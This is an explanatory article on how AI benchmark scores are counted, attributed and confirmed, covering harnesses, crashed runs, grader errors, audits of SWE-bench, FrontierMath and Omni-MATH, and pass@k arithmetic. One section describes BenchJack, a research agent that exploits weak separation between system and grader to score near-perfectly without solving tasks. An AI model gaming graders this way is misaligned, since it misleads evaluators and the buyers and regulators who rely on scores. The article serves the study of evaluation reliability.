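# How AI evaluation results are counted, attributed and confirmed

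## From a test run to a published claim

An AI evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence system. Someone gives the system a set of problems, records what it does and scores the outcome. The public usually sees the result as a single percentage. A benchmark is a fixed set of such problems with its scoring rules. Most of the systems tested run on a large language model, a program that has learned to write text and computer code by training on huge amounts of text. Many of them now work as agents, meaning the model uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads the results and decides what to do next.

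Anyone who publishes such a percentage makes three claims. The first is that a given number of attempts succeeded out of a given total. The second is that the system named in the headline produced those successes. The third is that readers should believe the figure, so it matters who has confirmed it. Following one made-up result from the beginning is the easiest way to see where each claim can go wrong, because all its numbers are known.

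### A made-up score of 70%

Suppose a developer's engineers collect 100 tasks to measure how well its new model can program. A task is one problem in a test, with its instructions and rules, such as "repair this program without editing the tests". The choice of tasks alone can determine most of the score. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs done at a computer's command line, report that Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, passes 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. For Terminal-Bench 4.0 they also removed saturated tasks, which strong models pass so reliably that the tasks no longer separate one model from another. If the engineers in the example removed twenty tasks that their model passes every time, the 70% they eventually publish would be 62%.

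A model by itself only produces text. To do anything else, it needs a harness (also called a "scaffold"), the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory and carries out its commands. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on other companies' models, found that switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A harness can also accidentally favour one model. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how a newer model outscored an older one largely because it tended to limit its database queries and so avoided a bug in the harness. Much of the improvement disappeared after an engineer fixed the bug.

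Engineers naturally adjust the harness and the wording of the instructions until the model does well. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists doing this on the same tasks that supply the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, suggests as a starting point that evaluators tune on 70 to 80% of the tasks and report only on the rest. The engineers in the example tune on all 100. If they had held back 25 and reported only on those, their score would have been fairer, but based on a quarter of the tasks.

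A run is one attempt by the system at one task, and its transcript is the full record of that attempt, including the messages, actions and any visible reasoning. Models can behave differently from one run to the next, so the engineers run each task four times, for 400 runs in all. They also decide how much the model may reason before it acts, and more reasoning does not always improve the result. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and corrected it two days later to say that Fable 5 had done best on a benchmark called Vending-Bench at "high" effort, not "max". A developer who tries every setting and reports the best result will usually publish a higher figure than one who chooses a single setting in advance.

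Twenty of the 400 runs crash, including every run on five tasks that need more memory than the test machines allow. The engineers exclude these twenty because they consider a crashed machine no evidence about the model. Of the remaining 380 runs, 266 pass, or 70%. A stricter colleague would count the twenty as failures, since a customer gets nothing from a program that has crashed, and the score would be 266 out of 400, or 66.5%. Another colleague would rerun the five tasks on bigger machines. If six of the twenty new runs passed, the score would be 272 out of 400, or 68%.

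Evaluators handle technical errors in different ways. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. Epoch AI scored technical errors as failures when it compared the companies that host open models, but for its regular published scores it resolves the errors first, except in pathological cases.

Rerunning crashed tasks on a bigger machine can make the test easier. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model and harness at six levels of computing resources. Between the strictest limit and no limit, the rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have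 failed anyway. Beyond that, the test became easier because the model began to succeed with methods that only work when memory is plentiful.

Next, a grader decides whether each run succeeded. The grader can be a set of software tests, an answer key, a person or another model. It can check the transcript or the state of things afterwards, and the two may disagree. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that says "Your flight has been booked" when the database might hold no reservation. Graders also have bugs. Suppose three of the 100 tasks ask for a program without specifying where to save it, but the tests check one particular folder. Anthropic notes that an audit of Terminal-Bench found this kind of fault. If the model writes a good program each time but saves it somewhere else, it fails all twelve runs. Fixing the tests changes the score to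 278 out of 380, or 73.2%. When the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, several tasks that no system had solved turned out to be solvable, and afterwards none remained unsolved.

What is left is arithmetic. With the faulty tests still in place, the model's record looks like this:

| Passes in four runs | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 4 | 48 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 |
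| 1 | 9 |
| 0 | 13 |
| All four runs crashed | 5 |

The engineers average over the completed runs and get their 70%. For a tool whose user can try several times and keep whatever works, the share of tasks with at least one pass might be the better measure, and that is 82%. A bank that needs the job done properly every time would want the share with four passes, which is 48%. (Specialists write these two measures as pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of runs.)

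The launch post then includes the claim that the model "solves 70% of programming tasks". The 70% is the share of runs that passed. The table doesn't show 70 solved tasks; the model passed 63 tasks at least three times and 73 at least twice. The claim also omits the harness, the effort setting, the five crashed tasks and any margin of error, which with 100 tasks would be several points either way. Launch posts often compare the figure with rival models' scores, which may come from quite different tests. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found 8 whose writers had rerun the rival models under one set-up. Language models classified the reports for that study, so the count may not be exact.

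Nobody in this story has cheated, and the same 400 runs would have supported figures as far apart as 48% and 82%.

### Who publishes results, and who acts on them

The 70% is a self-reported result, meaning that the system's developer measured and published it. Developers put such figures in launch posts and in system cards, which are long documents describing a new model's tests and risks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party, either the developer or someone else, had reported a score.

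Third-party evaluators, such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, test systems they did not develop. PYMNTS' *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes the Artificial Analysis index as an independent scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. The start-up Gray Swan, which tracks risky behaviour in new models, says it pays for its public assessments itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

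Benchmark owners write and maintain the tasks, and often keep a leaderboard. The roles can overlap. Google DeepMind develops models and also owns Humanity's First Exam, a test of how often a model gets easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a rival's model leads it at 92.4%. Government institutes also run tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary programme that supplies blind data, which developers are not meant to train on, and starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026).

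People act on these numbers. Anthropic states in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5 that its tests informed the decision to release the model under precautions it calls the AI Safety Level 3 Standard. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) points out that companies use coding scores to decide which tools to buy. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

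According to Ganhotra, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. A firm that chose its coding assistant by that score in 2025 therefore relied on a test that its publisher soon dropped. The top entries on coding leaderboards are also often only a few points apart, and Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points until someone has documented and matched the test conditions.

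### How many, due to what, confirmed by whom

It helps to check count, attribution and confirmation separately, because a result can be sound on two and fail on the third.

Scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, can be miscounted even when attribution and repetition pose no problem. Attribution is fairly simple because the model picks a letter without any tools, and other people can repeat the exam with the same questions and answer key. But Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder put twelve models through 5,406 questions and found 63 wrong answers in the key, as EconoTimes reported in *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). A model that answers all 63 correctly loses about 1.2 points, and loses them again each time someone repeats the exam with the old key.

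A gap between two Anthropic models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 can't be attributed to a difference in the models themselves. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, according to figures that R&D World (2026) took from Anthropic's system card. The count has no obvious problem, and Terminal-Bench's maintainers give a similar 83.8% for Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. But the two models share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The scores differ because Fable 5 comes with a safety filter, and when something triggers the filter during a run, an older model called Opus 4.8 takes over. The 84.3% is therefore a fair score for the whole product, including the filter and the older model.

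Anthropic's experiment with computing resources was carefully counted and attributed, but it lacks independent confirmation. The engineers changed only the resources, kept the model, harness and tasks fixed, and calculated that so large a difference would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. But Anthropic describes these experiments as internal, so readers have only the company's word for the 6-point difference. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later used the same method to set the limits for version 4.0, so they presumably find it convincing, but using the method is not the same as repeating Anthropic's measurement.

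Outsiders who want to repeat a developer's test often lack the information they need to start. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside party had reported scores. The developers' entries gave none of the basic settings needed for a re-run, and the outsiders' entries gave only 16.6% of them on average. An unconfirmed score may still be right. Epoch AI reports that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, match those of independent runs.

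## What is scored as a success

In the made-up example, a run succeeded if the program it produced passed a set of software tests. The condition that a run must meet to count as a pass is called a success criterion. The engineers wanted to know whether their model can program, but nobody can score an ability directly, so they scored the criterion instead and hoped that meeting it indicated the ability.

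In SWE-bench Verified, the recorded result can differ from how well the system did the task. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the system receives a bug report from an open-source project and the code from before the bug was fixed, and writes a patch, meaning a change to the code. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the system never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch must pass every test in both sets to count as a success. It can fix the bug and still fail a test, or pass every test but be so badly written that the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, would reject it.

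The same work can score very differently depending on the criterion. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a Claude model wrote programs for 102 data-analysis tasks and the best of three attempts counted. The programs ran properly on 92.2% of the tasks but produced the required result on 32.4%.

### Tests, answer keys, people and models

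Software tests are the usual way to grade code because they are fast and anyone can rerun them. They only cover what somebody managed to write a test for, which leaves out qualities such as whether the next programmer will understand the code.

An answer key suits questions with one short answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes this kind of scoring for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The system can reason at length and run code before submitting a small program that returns its answer. It earns one point if the answer is right and nothing otherwise, so a lucky guess scores as much as a full derivation, and a slip in the last line of a good derivation loses the point.

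Some benchmarks use an answer key for questions that don't suit one. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examined Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. It found 115 that ask for a proof, although the key holds only a short answer such as "Yes, proven", and 61 that rely on a picture, which was usually missing. When GPT-5 replied to one of these 61 problems that it needed the picture, the grader marked it wrong.

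People can judge a proof or a piece of writing as a whole, but they are slow and they disagree. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes an experiment in which mathematicians graded proofs by AI systems. Some correct proofs were so clumsy that they took hours to decipher. Others borrowed so heavily from published work, without citing it, that a journal would have rejected them for plagiarism. Whether such proofs count as successes depends on what the grader was asked to look for.

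Human graders can disagree widely. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR, which measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers of open-source projects to review patches. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) The patches included 47 that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers, who didn't know this, accepted only about 68% of them.

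Model graders cost less than people and can read free-form answers, but Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can have a sizable effect on a score. Ballon and colleagues graded the same answers to Omni-MATH problems with Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original grader, and with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and mathematicians checked 100 of those cases. Excluding cases where the problem or its answer key was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different. In one case, the expressions differed only in how far a fraction had been simplified.

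Like MMLU, Omni-MATH has errors in its answer key, which a better grader doesn't fix. In 11 of the 100 cases the key was incorrect or incomplete. One problem was to find every pair of whole numbers with a certain property, and the key listed four pairs but omitted 9 and 2, which also qualify. GPT-5 gave the complete answer, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to treat the key as correct.

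### Partial credit and full credit

A system that completes nine of the ten steps in an office task every time scores 90% with partial credit and zero with all-or-nothing credit.

SciCode is a set of 65 scientific programming problems that experts split into 288 smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, solved 26.0% of the small problems (75 of 288) and 4.6% of the whole ones (3 of 65). When the testers supplied scientific background, the figures rose to 35.4% and 12.3%. The same help raised the first score by about a third and more than doubled the second, so even the size of an improvement depends on whether small or whole problems are counted.

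METR's human-written patches received four different scores, depending on the measure of success. All of them passed the benchmark's software tests. The maintainers accepted 68% outright and rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. They rated the average patch as about 90% of the way there.

Whether partial or full credit is more useful depends on what an unfinished job is worth. Nine-tenths of a translation saves a translator most of the work, but a bank transfer that is only nine-tenths complete causes a problem. Partial credit also requires someone to decide how much each step is worth. Omni-MATH includes problems that ask for an estimate and award points for coming close. GPT-5 gave one estimate that deserved 18.44 points out of 20 under the contest's own rule, but the grader marked it wrong because it accepted only the exact answer. One system's partial-credit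 score is not comparable with another's full-credit score, because a system with 70% partial credit may finish fewer tasks than a system that completes 25% of them.

### What an imperfect grader does to a score

Three numbers are enough to describe how grading errors change a score. Let p be the true success rate, the share of runs in which the work is really correct. Let s be the share of correct work that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong work that it accepts. Then

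observed rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f

The first term counts correct work that gets through, and the second counts wrong work that gets through. Suppose the true rate is 60%, and the grader accepts 90% of correct work and 10% of wrong work. The observed rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. For 100 runs, the grader's decisions look like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 54 | 6 | 60 |
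| Wrong work | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The grader made ten mistakes, but most of them cancel out, so the score is off by only two points. Its mistakes won't always cancel, because it overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. A useless system would score 10% with this grader, and a perfect one would score 90%.

Anyone who knows s and f can work back to the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

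Here that gives (0.58 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.6, as it should. But the answer depends heavily on s and f. If the grader accepts all correct work and 20% of wrong work, the same observed 58% means a true rate of about 48%. If it accepts 80% of correct work and 5% of wrong work, the true rate is about 71%.

Evaluators seldom know s or f. To measure s, they need a varied collection of work they already know is correct, and identifying correct work takes a better grader than the one they have. The human-written patches in SWE-bench Verified all pass, but the tests came from the same pull requests as those patches, so this is weak evidence that the tests would accept a different, equally good solution. To measure f, someone has to check the runs that passed, and people have less reason to check a pass than a failure.

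It is also easy to confuse f and s with other rates. In the table, the grader accepts 10% of wrong runs, which is f, but 7% of the accepted runs are wrong (4 of 58). That second figure depends on the system being tested as well as the grader. If a much weaker system were right only 10% of the time, the same grader would accept 9 correct runs and 9 wrong ones out of 100, so half the passes would be wrong. Similarly, METR had maintainers look at 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 bug reports, and found valid patches for only one of the 27. That is encouraging, but it measures the share of rejected work that was good, while s is the share of good work that the tests accept. METR also notes that it didn't pick the patches at random.

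### Audits of three benchmarks

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject correct work. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug report, so a patch that does the same job under another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the bug report. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

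OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect to find bad tests, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 are faulty, and more if there are faults among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI has called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low". That is a fair description of 16% when systems score 30%, but the best published score had reached 80.9% by the time of OpenAI's audit. If none of the 82 problems were solvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 percentage points higher.

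OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated the flagged tasks and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The lower figure makes sense, since a task can be broken but still solvable.

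The best models must be passing some of the broken tasks. They score 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, according to OpenAI. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 percentage points, so at least 10 points come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. In other cases, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from its training data.

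FrontierMath had faults in its problems and answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked them, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. That percentage describes the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, which suggests that the usual vetting isn't enough when a single problem can take a specialist days.

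### High scores without solving anything

Those audits mostly found good work that graders reject. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead looked for ways to get credit for tasks that weren't done. They built BenchJack, a program that directs an AI coding agent to search a benchmark for weaknesses and then get the highest score it can without doing the tasks. The agent had to follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a system during a normal test.

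BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving any tasks. It scored below 90% on the tenth. It reported 219 separate flaws, and the most damaging ones arose because the benchmarks didn't properly separate the system under test from the grader.

In the formula, f can be close to 1 for work that someone has designed to fool the grader, so a high score alone doesn't prove that a system did the work. These results don't mean that published scores on the nine benchmarks are false, because f may still be low for honest mistakes. Whether systems exploit such weaknesses in real tests is a separate question that has to be checked in their transcripts.

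Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmarks. On the four with the best basic design, three rounds of repairs cut the share of tasks where BenchJack found an exploit from near 100% to below 10%, and to zero on two of them. On others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a round of repairs stopped the original exploit, but BenchJack soon found another. Even specialists can mix up s and f. The paper describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified as finding tests that wrong solutions could pass, but OpenAI's headline finding was that the tests reject correct solutions.

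### Passing the tests and being accepted

METR's two studies of coding agents compare passing tests with a stricter criterion, whether a project would use the code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand. None was ready to merge, including the 4 that had passed the tests. Three of those 4 did what the task asked, but they lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a task from scratch.

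The earlier study covered only 15 patches from one model, and its reviewers didn't work on the projects. In the 2026 study, the four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a rate of 34%, for example, would get 50%. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 points below the test score, and the unadjusted rate was about 35 points below it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

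The adjustment isn't perfect. The human patches were already part of the projects, so a maintainer might have recognised some of them and judged them more leniently, which would make the gap look too large. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. METR also notes that the agents had only one try, while a human developer normally gets comments and revises, and that the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

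Maintainers rejected some of the patches over style, which may not matter to a user who only wants the bug gone. For those patches, the tests measured a narrower ability than the maintainers had in mind. Other rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke something else, so the test results were wrong.

The choice between the two criteria also changes a model's time horizon. Here, that is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. METR calculated a time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of about 50 minutes when the tests determined success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers' decisions did. METR warns that the exact values are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but it considers the large difference between them well supported.

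### Can a flawed grader still rank systems correctly?

Many people accept that scores are somewhat inaccurate and still use them to tell which system is better. This can work if the grader accepts correct work at the same rate, s, for both systems and wrong work at the same rate, f. The gap between their observed scores is then the true gap multiplied by (s − f), so the better system stays ahead as long as s is greater than f. With s at 0.9 and f at 0.1, a true lead of 10 points becomes an observed lead of 8.

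According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a second-hand account, scores seem to have risen across the board when FrontierMath was corrected, but the order of the models stayed broadly the same, even though two in five problems had contained errors.

The argument fails if the grader's error rates differ between systems. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and scores 58%, as before. System B is right only 55% of the time, but its solutions include the unstated details that the tests check for, so all of its correct work passes. B scores 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.1, or 59.5%, which is higher than A's score. This could well happen on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found evidence that models trained on a problem were more likely to pass its underspecified tests.

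METR's figures may show such a reversal. GPT-5 has a slightly longer time horizon than Claude Opus 4 when tests determine success (39 minutes against 35), but a shorter one when maintainers' decisions do (2 minutes against 4). These are the unstable estimates mentioned earlier, so the reversal may not be real, but METR also found that GPT-5's code was substantially weaker in quality than the Anthropic models' code.

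Ballon and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they had two graders, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, mark the same answers from five models. The graders ranked the models differently, with Gemini 3 Pro moving up to first place under GPT-5 mini. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another 3.9 points higher, so changing the grader could shift the gap between two models by almost 16 points.

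## Attempts, denominators and margins of error

Even a perfect grader only decides whether each attempt succeeded. To turn those decisions into a score, an evaluator has to choose what to count and what to divide by, and estimate how much of the result could be luck.

### Counting tasks, runs, actions or systems

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and has models attack them. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts (30%) and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69%). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never took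 over the whole network, but it averaged 16 steps, almost three-quarters of Mythos Preview's average.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. It completed both ranges at least once, so its result is 2 out of 2 when counted by range and 9 out of 20, or 45%, when counted by attempt.

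The unit can also be a single action that an agent takes during a run, such as executing a command. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions in each of 100 runs, and 20 of those 5,000 actions delete a file that it should have kept. A developer could truthfully publish an error rate of 0.4% of actions whether the deletions happened in 20 different runs or all in the same run. But 20% of runs lost a file in the first case, and only 1% did in the second.

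Headlines such as "only one of eight models completed the attack" count the models that finished at least once, so they depend on how many runs each model had. In AISI's first test, Claude Opus 4.5 had five runs at the full budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while Mythos Preview had ten. A model with a 10% chance of finishing on each run has a 41% chance of finishing at least once in five runs and a 65% chance in ten.

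### Several attempts at the same task

Suppose a system attempts one task ten times and succeeds three times. Its single-run success rate, or pass@1, is 0.30. Its pass@5 is the probability that at least one of five runs succeeds. The usual estimate comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs, c is the number of successes, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of groups of k runs in which every run failed. In the example, there are 252 ways to choose five runs from ten, and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. With k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, the same 0.30 as before.

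The 2021 paper shows that raising the failure rate to the fifth power and subtracting the result from 1 consistently underestimates pass@5. With a 70% failure rate, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. To see why it underestimates, suppose a system has an even chance of success on every run, so its true pass@2 is 0.75, and an evaluator runs it twice. A quarter of the time both runs fail, and both methods give 0. A quarter of the time both succeed, and both methods give 1. In the remaining half, one run succeeds, and the shortcut gives 0.75 while the formula gives 1. Averaged over many tests, the shortcut gives 0.625 and the formula gives the correct 0.75.

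The formula only works if the n runs are separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using it on the test cases for a single program. A program that passes only 8 of its 10 test cases has failed, but putting n = 10 and c = 8 into the formula gives a pass@3 of 1.

Another measure is the majority vote, in which the system answers several times and submits its most common answer. This helps if the system is usually right and can hurt if it is usually wrong. If three of ten answers are correct, a random group of five contains at least three correct ones 8% of the time, compared with 92% if seven are correct. The result also depends on how many of the wrong answers match. If the seven wrong answers are all different, two matching correct ones are enough to win, and the 8% rises to 50%.

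In best-of-n, the system makes n attempts and a selector, such as another model or a set of tests, picks one to submit. A selector that always recognises a correct attempt achieves pass@n, and one that picks at random achieves pass@1. If an evaluator uses the benchmark's own hidden tests as the selector, the best-of-n score equals pass@n.

For the system with three successes in ten runs, the measures compare as follows:

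| Measure | Question it answers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | How often does one attempt work? | 0.30 |
| pass@5 | Does at least one of five attempts work? | 0.92 |
| All five | Do five attempts in a row all work? | 0 |
| Majority vote of five | Is the most common of five answers right? | 0.08 to 0.50 |
| Best of five | Is the attempt that the selector picks right? | 0.30 to 0.92 |

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of its tasks' pass@k values, and it cannot be calculated from the average pass@1 alone. A system with a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt has a pass@1 of 0.30 and a pass@5 of 0.83. A system that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 0.30, but its pass@5 is still 0.30 because extra attempts don't help.

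Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 of the hardest FrontierMath problems, one in the web app and one in Epoch AI's own harness. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so it solved four of them twice. That total is higher than the six it would have reached by solving the same problems both times. If its chance of success had been one in eight on every problem, the expected total would have been about eleven, and it would probably have solved no more than one problem twice. Epoch AI gives the eight out of 48 as the model's pass@2, although the two runs had different set-ups.

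NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarises the institute's statistical guidance, gives an example using two sets of questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both. Each model answered any given question about simple tables fairly consistently, but was more likely to get a question about logical validity right on one run and wrong on the next, so retrying should help more with the logic questions. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to a draft of separate NIST guidance, proposes that evaluators treat reliability as a goal in its own right, because accuracy is "necessary but insufficient". The response draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, but describes its findings as preliminary.

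### Crashes, refusals and dropped tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that GPT-5, like o3 and o4-mini before it, attempted only 477 of the 500 tasks, so this score means about 357 successes. On the full benchmark, GPT-5 would have scored 71.4% (357 of 500) if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and 76.0% (380 of 500) if it had passed them all.

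This band is 4.6 percentage points wide whatever the model's score, because 23 of the 500 tasks are missing. Epoch AI drops 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, which gives a band of 3.2 points. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives a band of 2.2 points. It later fixed the problems and used all 500.

GPT-5's full score need not be at either extreme. It would still be about 74.9% if the missing tasks are about as hard for it as the others. But the range between the extremes is wide compared with the differences people care about. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists the top three models on 1 September 2026 at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, so only four tasks separate first place from third.

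Dropping the same tasks for every system allows a fair comparison on the tasks that remain. Crashed runs are harder to handle because they differ from system to system and often aren't random. Hard tasks tend to need longer runs, which have more time to crash, so leaving out crashes can remove more hard tasks than easy ones. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models cut answers off at a shorter length than they advertised, which presumably affects the questions that need the most reasoning.

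Repeating a crashed run is reasonable, provided the evaluator doesn't also repeat ordinary failures. A system that succeeds 30% of the time would score 51% if every failure were retried once, and the evaluator should report that score as pass@2. A developer who picks the best of several model versions for each benchmark raises its scores in much the same way.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count refusals. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, fails in 20 and refuses the other 20 because the tasks look dangerous. For a customer, the score is 60%, because refusals leave the work undone, as failures do. Among the 80 runs the model attempted, the score is 75%. If someone got around the refusals, the success rate across all 100 runs could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The 75% isn't a safe estimate of that rate, because the refused tasks may be harder or easier than the rest. Evaluators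 sometimes also discard runs in which the system broke the rules, which is another reason to publish the number of runs behind a score before and after exclusions.

### Two, three or five of 68 problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and AI systems have recently solved several that had been open for years. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that announcements of such solutions are "a numerator without a denominator", because nobody discloses which other problems the systems tried and failed to solve. Their benchmark supplies a denominator of 68 problems. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, a system must prove or disprove it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

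Five models each got one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 problems, or 3%, and the other four solved none.

Astra would have scored 3 out of 68 if one of its solutions had not exceeded the $300 spending limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the testers measured its spending at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and runs that appeared to stop at $300 had really spent between $545 and $572. Another run ended earlier because Astra disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left this solution out of the score because it went over the limit. They admit that the correction isn't perfect, because Astra's budget display still showed about $140 left when it had really spent $300, and Astra might have worked differently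 if the display had been accurate.

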